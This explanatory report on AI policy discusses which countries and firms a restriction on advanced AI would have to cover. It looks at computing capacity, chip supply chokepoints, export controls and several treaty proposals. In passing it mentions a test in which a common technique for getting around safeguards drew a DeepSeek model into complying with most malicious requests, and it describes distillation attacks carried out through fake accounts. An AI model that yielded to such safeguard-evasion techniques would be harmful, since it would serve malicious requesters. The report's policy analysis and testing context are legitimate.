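# Which states and firms an AI restriction must cover: computing power, chip supply and researchers

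## What coverage means and how it is counted

An AI restriction is a rule that limits which artificial intelligence systems people may build or run. One government can adopt it as domestic law, or several can agree on it by treaty. Either way, it binds only some of the actors who could build such systems. Coverage is the share of a needed input, such as specialized computer chips, that falls under the rule. Different countries and companies hold different inputs, so the states and firms that must cooperate with a restriction depend on which input it regulates.

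*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Suppose the United States, China and most of Europe join such a treaty and one well-funded state does not. Developers in the member states (the parties) stop at the cap, but a developer in the state that stayed out (a non-party) can exceed it, given enough chips. Whether the treaty still works depends on how many chips the non-party has, whether it can get more, and whether anyone there knows how to train a large model.

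### Counting operations and chips

In training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on a large body of data. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. The unit of work for both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is a speed. The draft treaty caps the total number of FLOP, so a slow computer can also reach the cap if it runs for long enough.

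To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at half their top speed in the faster 8-bit format. On the same assumptions, ten thousand H100s would take about 28 hours. A non-party could therefore break the cap without much of a computing industry.

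A percentage can therefore mislead. World AI computing capacity has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI. A treaty that covered 99 percent of that capacity would leave out 171,000 H100-equivalents, seventeen times the fleet in the last example. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also warns that a large enough number of untracked chips can undo a restriction, even if the large majority of chips are easy to find.

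The count is also imprecise. An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed but ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an online collection from a research group that tracks computing power, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some chips are also hard to count. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque.

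What a restriction must cover depends heavily on whether it limits training or inference. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but then run on a cluster of only a few. A cap on training has to reach the big clusters, which are expensive and draw a great deal of power. A rule about what people do with a finished model would have to reach a great many small clusters, as well as copies of the model. The parameters of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

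### Chips, factories and people

A restriction can cover the chips already in use, the capacity to make new ones, or the people who know how to build advanced AI.

A restriction on chips in use must cover the United States, because Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up there since 2022, compared with about 10 percent in China. It is harder to name the firms that a restriction must cover, because Epoch AI notes that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use. A rule for chip owners would therefore bind different companies than a rule for developers.

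Counting the capacity to make chips adds Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which matter here because of a handful of firms. Controls on chip production affect future supply but not the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues think those existing chips still matter, because a chip that escapes monitoring is as dangerous in a large world stock as in a small one. Others think they hardly matter, since new production will soon dwarf the old stock.

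Ranking countries by expertise gives a different list again. Stanford HAI finds that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers, but China leads in publications and citations, and its count among the hundred most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. Switzerland and Singapore lead per head of population, though neither holds a chokepoint in chipmaking. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict.

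People are harder to cover than hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares the inputs to AI by how easily outsiders can detect each one, how easily its holder can keep others from using it, how well it can be measured and how few suppliers it has. The paper rates computing power high on all four. It rates talent medium on three and low on measurement, partly because citation counts favor older researchers. Civil liberties also rightly limit what a government may do to track or confine a scientist. Algorithms rate lowest on detection and exclusion. Anyone can copy a published method, whereas a chip that one developer is using at full capacity is unavailable to others.

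### How an AI chip is made, and by whom

Engineers first design the chip's circuits and their physical layout, which takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The largest designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's chips supplied over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025.

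A factory then has to print the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 30 centimeters across. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues caution that substitutes for EUV might also produce high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently.

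TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it began production in the United States in 2025 and is investing in Japan and Germany. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on TSMC. Huawei lost access to it under American export controls and now relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI attributes roughly 6 percent of the AI chips of 2025 to Huawei.

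The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), HBM's share of the cost of an AI chip's components grew from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. The three makers have in effect sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027.

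Packaging joins the processor and memory. The leading method places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. TSMC also does roughly 90 percent of this work. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited global production of AI chips more than fabrication did.

Server assembly comes next and is much less concentrated. Assemblers mount the packaged chips on boards and add power supplies, cooling and network links. Many companies can do this, including Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro of the United States. The finished servers go to data centers. The largest data center owners are called hyperscalers, and three of them (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold 63 percent of the market for cloud infrastructure. The United States has 5,427 data centers of all kinds, more than ten times as many as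 any other country.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts most of these steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. EUV machines score 10,000 and advanced packaging scores 8,100, which is 90 squared. HBM scores 4,174, equivalent to a market of between two and three equal firms, and cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, equivalent to about seven. So a government restricting AI through its suppliers would find far fewer of them among the makers of chips and machines than among the owners of data centers.

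Other countries' chip supply also depends on China, which produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. In 2024, China banned gallium exports to the United States.

### Consent and denial of supply

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that so few firms can perform that those firms, or their governments, can deny it to everyone else. Governments usually do this through export controls, which are laws that require a license to sell listed goods or services abroad. The United States has applied such controls to China's purchases of advanced AI chips since 2022. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain.

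A chokepoint gives its holder power mostly through the ability to refuse to sell. Akimitsu explains this with cost shares. If an input makes up one percent of a product's cost, doubling its price adds only about one percent to the total, but if nobody will sell the input, the product can't be made. This describes gallium well but HBM less well, because memory is now so large a share of the product's cost that a price increase hurts too.

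Proposals for an AI restriction often rely on both consent and denial. A state consents by joining an agreement and making the rule law on its own territory. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, it also admits inspectors to its data centers. A firm comes under a restriction through the law of a country where it does business, or through a condition on something it wants, such as permission to buy chips. A restriction on a firm can therefore have effects beyond the borders of the state that regulates it. For instance, Nvidia must follow American law, although TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan and customers install them in many countries. Denial requires no agreement from its target, because suppliers refuse to sell to it.

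Denial therefore gives weaker assurance. A state cut off from supplies keeps the chips it has, is free to train whatever it likes on them and has no duty to admit inspectors. It also has a strong reason to smuggle chips or learn to make them, and Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that domestic chip production could eventually make control through the supply chain impossible. The advantage of denial is that fewer governments have to take part. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that export controls keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments are needed to monitor them. They add that American domestic law might be enough by itself in the short term, if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved the country's lead.

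The draft treaty combines the two methods. Parties may sell AI chips to one another, with tracking and a presumption of approval, while sales to non-parties face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking machines. Even a sale between parties would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a chip is useful for a few years but a factory can keep producing chips long after its owner has left the treaty. A non-party could still rent monitored computing time in a party's data center. Belfield would use import restrictions as an inducement, allowing a state to import advanced chips only if it accepted regulation that an international agency had certified.

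Taiwan is hard to fit into any of these schemes because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status is in dispute. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could let Taiwan consent to an AI agreement without signing it.

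People who want an AI restriction disagree mainly about whose consent it needs. Some want the United States and China to agree first and then bring in everyone else. Others want the United States and its allies to use their hold on the chip supply to constrain China. Critics of that approach argue that China can make or obtain enough chips that no restriction will last unless it agrees. Another proposal is for a coalition of supplier states, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, to act without either great power. Others would start with companies, arguing that a small number of them own most of the chips or train the largest models.

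## Agreements that begin with the United States and China and aim at everyone

Some people want an AI restriction to reach every country because they fear that a single project could build superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If the first superintelligence is likely to escape human control and kill everyone, banning it at home does not protect a country, because a project in any country outside the agreement could still build it. A post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, describes this objection to MIRI's proposal at some length and then tries to answer it.

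Scher and colleagues give rough estimates of how long other developers would take to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. If only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might need about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Reaching superintelligence would take longer, but nobody knows how much longer.

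The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and usually gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. The world has survived these exceptions, but Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange. By their standard, an AI treaty with one such exception would have failed.

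A partial agreement could make things worse. Cautious states are more likely to join, so reckless ones can advance AI while the others hold back. A state outside the agreement might try to build superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it. Other countries that find out will probably try to sabotage the project. But a party to the agreement that has plenty of chips and doubts the sabotage will work may quit and join the race. The agreement could then collapse long before the outsider built superintelligence.

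Researchers and firms can also move to countries outside the agreement, or threaten to. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a non-party would gain a lot by attracting even a handful of them. A company outside the agreement avoids the cost of complying with it and can undercut companies inside, which then have a reason to lobby their own governments against joining. A party could also secretly move its forbidden research abroad. The parties have to pay for monitoring all the countries outside. That cost is highest at the start, when there are many countries to monitor and few parties to share the work, and it is hardest for small states to bear.

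Much of this argument depends on the contested premise that one project could be fatal everywhere. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. For smaller harms, a restriction that doesn't cover everyone can still do a lot of good. For example, a country that limits AI surveillance at home protects its own citizens whatever its neighbors do.

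If the premise is right, no country can be left able to build superintelligence, but not every country has to sign. A state with no AI chips and no way to get them could stay out without much danger to anyone. The two most detailed proposals for a worldwide restriction both rely on this. They begin with the United States and China and would use the two countries' combined power to bring in the others or hold them back.

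### How the MIRI draft treats outsiders

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council can later admit other states that have significant power or leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. In an emergency, the agreement's technical body can immediately tighten the limits on training, chip clusters and research, and the changes last 30 days unless the council objects. It might need to do so if researchers in a country outside the agreement found a much more efficient way to train AI.

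Any state may join the draft agreement, which sets harsh terms for those that don't. Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures that other parties take to prevent such development in non-party states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires less of its nuclear-armed members, which promise only not to help others acquire nuclear weapons.

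The draft would restrict non-parties mainly by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. MIRI argues that if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, no other country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Non-parties would keep the chips they already have, but chips break down with use and become obsolete, so the AI computing power that no party controls or monitors should shrink, though only over years. Parties would have to gather their own chips into monitored facilities, partly so that outsiders could not train forbidden models on them over the internet.

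States that join would get supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Richer parties would give poorer ones technical assistance and share the costs of monitoring. A country that stayed out would also lose customers, because parties would ban imports of AI services developed in non-party states. A company that moved abroad to escape the rules could no longer sell to the United States or China. However, an import ban would do little against a military project that needs no customers.

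Under Article VIII, parties would make it unlawful for their citizens and companies to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish, equip or otherwise enable banned research anywhere in the world. An American researcher who took a forbidden job in a country outside the agreement would break American law and risk arrest. Governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from traveling to rogue states. They would interview researchers and place auditors in selected organizations to detect secret moves. They would also fund safer research jobs for former AI developers, making those developers more expensive for a rogue state to hire. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum.

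These duties bind only the parties' own people. The coalition could influence a non-party's citizens only through diplomacy and economic pressure. The same limit applies to inspections, which the draft allows at 24 hours' notice when there are credible concerns. The coalition would depend on shared intelligence and whistleblowers to learn what is happening in a non-party.

Articles XI and XII of the draft allow "protective actions" against any state that seems to be moving toward superintelligence, whether or not it is a party. These start with sanctions and escalate to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, the coalition could destroy the project. MIRI compares this with the treatment of North Korea, which faced crippling sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and of Iran, whose nuclear program other countries have repeatedly sabotaged. The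 North Korean example offers little reassurance, since the country has nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

A state that wants to leave must spend twelve months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters and other assets that could be used to build superintelligence, and it remains subject to protective actions afterwards. The rule exists because a state with a large stock of chips would be especially dangerous once it left. But a government that was leaving in order to race would have little reason to dismantle its data centers first. The rest of the coalition might be able to force a small state to comply, but forcing the United States or China would mean threatening a nuclear-armed superpower.

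MIRI concludes that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker." This is compatible with the draft treaty's statement that an effective halt must extend to all countries, if the halt must apply everywhere but not every country must join. Scher and colleagues also expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could either recruit other potential developers or suppress their work.

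MIRI concedes in the post that a pause without global coverage cannot fully eliminate the risk, and considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. Research in a country outside the agreement might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing power, although MIRI thinks this would take many years in a country with few chips. Delay makes the scheme harder because algorithms and hardware keep improving. So MIRI's claim that partial adoption can work applies to a coalition missing only minor states, but not to one missing China.

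### Plan A

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a detailed fictional scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters had earlier described an uncontrolled AI race in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it a recommendation, not a prediction, though they thought it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

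Companies in both countries keep training better models under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and spend roughly a decade using it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains how coverage would work. He wrote some of the scenario but speaks only for himself in the post. The two governments do not trust each other, so the deal has to be safe for each of them even if the other cheats as much as it can. They start with new chips, ordering the designers and factories to supply only licensed customers and sending auditors to check. Then they look for existing chips. Most are in enormous data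 centers that use whole power plants' worth of electricity and are hard to hide. To find the rest, the governments follow the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The scenario estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

The chips then move to licensed data centers, which inspectors from the other country can visit. The equipment to monitor what the chips are doing does not exist yet, but Alexander thinks it could be ready in one or two years. Each government would then know what happens on nearly all of the other's chips.

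Plan A attributes the missing 1.5 percent to cheating by the two founders and assumes that each will hide as many chips as it can. It calculates that a secret project on that scale would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and it plans for the deal to be over by about then. This is one of the less certain parts of the plan. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had differing intuitions about covert projects and that the team still has "substantial uncertainty" about them.

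Other countries join later as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers." They agree to follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth that AI produces. He adds that their membership "isn't strictly necessary," since no other country can do much with AI. They do seem to get some say, however. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes a provision under which a training practice counts as unacceptable if a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining clout, generally agree that it is unsafe. The essay objects that this gives the parties better information about one another but still leaves the outcome to brute force, which agreements between equals are usually meant to avoid.

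The threat of force also holds the deal together. Under an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, each side keeps its data centers vulnerable so that if one breaks the deal, the other can disable its chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why the plan needs something like this. Plan A allows the world's stock of chips to keep growing while it holds back improvements in algorithms. If the deal broke down, the resulting race could be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. Forethought considers this a small drawback for someone who already expects disaster, but a serious one for someone who puts the risk of extinction without a deal at 10 percent.

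Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that making data centers vulnerable to attack would keep the peace. A country can hide nuclear missiles in submarines and still retaliate after an attack, which removes much of the reason to strike first. Data centers that are vulnerable by design offer no such protection, so in a false alarm a government might destroy the other side's chips for fear of losing its own. Nobody can credibly threaten to destroy chips that haven't been found, so the threat also does not help much with a secret project or with a non-party that hides its hardware.

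### Whom each plan needs on the first day

Neither plan can start without both the United States and China. Both lead in AI, and either could overtake the other by staying out. China also matters because it is trying to build every step of the chip supply chain for itself. If it stayed out, it could become a supplier of advanced chips to other non-parties, which would otherwise have nowhere to buy them.

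The plans differ more over the states that supply chips. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key players, along with the United States and China. Alexander thinks control of supply will be easy, because all the companies and factories he has in mind are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes." His examples are chip designers and chip factories, and do not include ASML, which makes the EUV machines, or SK Hynix and Samsung, which make much of the high-bandwidth memory. Plan A would need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to enforce its rules from the first day, even if they joined only later. Friedman objects that the plan treats other countries as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors." The objection seems fair, since a government that can stop the supply of an essential part has bargaining power.

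Both plans would also have to reach chips in other countries early on. About 18 percent of AI computing power, or roughly three million H100-equivalents, is outside the United States and China, based on Epoch AI's country shares and Stanford HAI's world total. Washington and Beijing therefore could not get to 98.5 percent by searching only their own territory. American law would reach some of the remaining chips through the companies that own them, but the two governments would need host countries' help to reach the others. MIRI's plan is more explicit about how to get that help. It would offer countries with many chips trade and access to AI technology, and use sanctions and visa bans if that failed.

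States with few chips and no part in chipmaking can join later under either plan. MIRI wants them to join eventually because each one that does is one fewer to monitor. In Plan A, including them is mostly a way to share the benefits.

The coverage an agreement needs also depends on how long it has to last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could continue for decades. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued, the chips left outside the agreement would become more dangerous every year, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough to train a dangerous model. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, and has to reach researchers in every country. Plan A has a shorter horizon. Alexander notes that arms control agreements tend not to last, and that New START, the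 last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. He wants to get the deal's benefits within a decade or two, before it falls apart or a university's computers can train a dangerous model.

Plan A's openness makes this deadline more pressing. If AI research is public, countries outside the agreement can read it, and only a lack of chips holds them back. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might well publish a method so efficient that limits on data centers no longer mattered, and wanted to restrict what AI researchers may tell one another. One of the scenario's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if the political will appeared and someone found a way to reduce that harm. The disagreement affects which countries an agreement must cover,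 because under Plan A a country without chips is harmless only while training a dangerous model takes a great many of them.

China has some reason to accept a deal like Plan A. Alexander points out that China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and he thinks its leaders share some of the American worries about AI. Others doubt that Beijing would agree or comply. The United States may find a deal harder to accept, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up its technological lead. They wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In September 2026, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, still considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but saw a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous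 risks.

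## The case for a coalition of allies without China

If the United States and China cannot agree on a broad restriction, the United States could try to set one up with its allies. O'Keefe (2024) notes in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. These countries may not need China to take part, because they control the supply of chips that every leading AI developer has to buy.

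The argument for this coalition is that its members could control who gets advanced chips. A developer at the frontier has to keep buying large numbers of new chips because older ones soon stop being competitive. Only a few firms can supply them, and those firms' governments already coordinate export controls. The governments could therefore allow sales only to states that follow agreed rules, such as safety tests for large models and inspections of large data centers. States that want the chips would accept the rules, and any that refused would fall further behind with each generation of chips but could join later. China might refuse permanently, but it makes too few advanced chips for its own developers, so it could hardly supply other states that refused.

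Parts of such a coalition already exist, since several allies have joined the American export controls on chips. O'Keefe compares the next step to COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

The American AI diffusion rule of January 2025 is the nearest any government has come to setting terms for the whole world. It sorted countries into three groups: close allies that could buy chips almost freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia that could not buy them, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) says this apparently opened a loophole that for months let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy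 Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. President Trump had said China should not have those chips. The coalition's terms would depend heavily on Washington, and one change of policy there could undo them.

### Belfield's design

Belfield offers the most detailed version of the idea. The proposal starts with national laws that require companies to notify their government before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Regulators could later demand a risk assessment and refuse permission for runs they consider too dangerous. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would turn the national rules into common standards and check that states follow them.

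A Secure Chips Agreement would support these standards. Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that don't comply with the atomic agency's safeguards. Parties to the chips agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to states that don't comply with the AI agency's standards. They would also track their own chips and not use them for excessively risky training runs. That last duty makes the agreement an AI restriction as well as an export control. The agreement sets no permanent limit, though, because Belfield wants the agency to promote frontier AI and make it safe rather than halt it.

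The scheme would come in gradually. At a minimum, a registry of chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would later make random checks, and new chips would carry security features, such as a way to verify their location. The parties would withhold chips from states that stayed out of the agency only after these steps. The rules would affect few products, since only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

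Belfield argues that such a coalition is feasible by comparing it with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a set of states that coordinate their nuclear exports. The group has to control goods with as many as 59 makers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have at most three. A buyer can still get a product if 58 of its 59 makers refuse to sell it, but ASML alone can keep EUV machines from a buyer if no other firm makes them.

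The comparison is limited because the number of makers shows how few firms have to refuse to sell, but not how long a determined state would need to build a substitute. O'Keefe adds that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so refusing to sell them does more damage to ordinary business.

The last part of Belfield's design is a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would train the largest models. It resembles the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the cost and get limited access while the United States benefits most. Chipmakers could sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to no one else. Other developers would use older chips or build on the partnership's models. Governments could then control the riskiest training runs without formally banning private ones. The number of frontier projects might fall from about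 four to one, which Belfield admits would concentrate power. Belfield ranks the partnership above both a private project and a national one for safety and legitimacy, but below both for feasibility.

Belfield expects China to stay outside these arrangements. Sharing an agency with China would reduce the risk that one side undercuts the other on safety, but Belfield thinks general hostility, Chinese anger at the export controls and American fears of espionage would probably prevent it. Belfield defends the chips agreement as less hostile than the current controls, because China could buy advanced chips if it proved that it complies. But an agency that excludes China would be poorly placed to certify China's compliance. The offer to join later is more believable for a country such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which buys many chips and might resent the conditions but has no chip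 industry comparable to China's.

O'Keefe tries to make the conditions more attractive by sharing the benefits. Under Chips for Peace, members would regulate their own frontier AI, deny chips to states that might undercut them, and help poorer members with cash, computing capacity or subsidized access to AI models. The help would have to be generous, but a state that received chips or model parameters could leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe leaves open whether China should join. If China builds its own chip industry, he writes, the scheme "would be seriously weakened" without China as a member.

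### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, also proposes that the United States and its allies use their control of chips against China. However, it argues for keeping a lead rather than limiting AI, and it proposes no cap on training, no pause and no safety conditions for countries that buy chips.

The paper imagines two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China's government and companies have adopted AI faster, and cheap Chinese systems are spreading through poorer countries. Anthropic fears that China would then use AI to repress people at home, carry out cyberattacks and shift the military balance.

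To reach the first scenario, Anthropic wants the government to tighten controls on chipmaking machines and act against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. It also wants the government to help stop distillation attacks, in which a developer uses fake accounts to collect large numbers of answers from a rival's model and trains its own model on them. Third, it wants the government to promote exports of American AI. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict and would gain commercially from all three measures, though that does not make its argument wrong.

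Anthropic argues in the paper that a close race would make AI less safe, because companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also points to weaker safety practices in China, where only 3 of 13 leading developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a test by an American government center, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

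### What a lead buys

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making sure its own systems were safe and still be in front. He argued that one law can cover all American companies, but that no law binds both the United States and China. He saw export controls as a way to widen the gap without building faster at home. He conceded that the approach might prove futile.

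A lead like that could remove much of the need for Chinese consent, at least for a while, because the coalition could restrict its own developers without worrying that China would overtake them. But the lead has to be large to start with. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the lead at "at least several months", so a six-month delay might use up all of it. Even a two-year lead would allow only a few such delays, since China would keep advancing during each one.

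The lead also has to belong to the developer that would delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, contains a promise to delay development if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could replace its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Its competitors include other American companies, so a two-year American lead over China would not trigger the promise if OpenAI or Google were a month behind Anthropic.

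Under an earlier version of the policy, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company now says that if one developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its one other firm commitment to delay applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then hold back until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Using a national lead to gain time for safety would therefore require a law that binds every American developer, or a single project like Belfield's.

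There is little sign that a lead would produce such a law. Lawfare quotes politicians and lobbyists who invoke the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI. Senator Ted Cruz has said that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Supporters of a lead can reply that a larger one would relieve this pressure. But Feith, who believes the United States already has a substantial advantage in computing power, wants to pair strict export controls with light regulation at home. Anthropic's own scenario of a commanding lead doesn't include a slowdown either. In that scenario, American companies keep releasing much more capable models, and the "breathing room" is used to set rules and norms.

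Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues. When teams don't know how capable their rivals are, adding more teams raises the danger at low levels of capability but lowers it at higher ones. This is only indirect evidence against a lead, because it concerns the number of competitors, not the distance between them. Ding's stronger objection is that tighter chip controls make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, which Anthropic says it wants to do.

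Ding also questions the timing. Technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through economies and armies. If AI does the same, export controls bring less benefit and give China longer to build its own chip industry. Amodei accepted in the interview that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but thought the critical period would be over by 2030. Ding's history shows how slowly societies adopt a technology, but it doesn't show how soon a company could build a dangerous system. If that happens within a few years, a temporary lead could be enough, but a restriction that has to last for decades could not depend on one.

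### The chips China already has

Denying a country chips limits its total computing power, but not how it uses the chips it has. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares computing power to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many or sell them as widely. RAND put China's share of computing capacity at 12 percent and the American share at 77 percent, and still expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025. American companies use only part of their capacity to train their best models, so a Chinese company can keep up by concentrating its capacity on a single project.

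Many chips have also reached China despite export controls. In 2024, Belfield judged that smuggling was relatively small. By June 2026, Feith was citing an independent estimate that smugglers had brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate was about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power. RAND describes another large failure, in which TSMC made about three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. Together, the dies provided as much computing power as about a million H100s.

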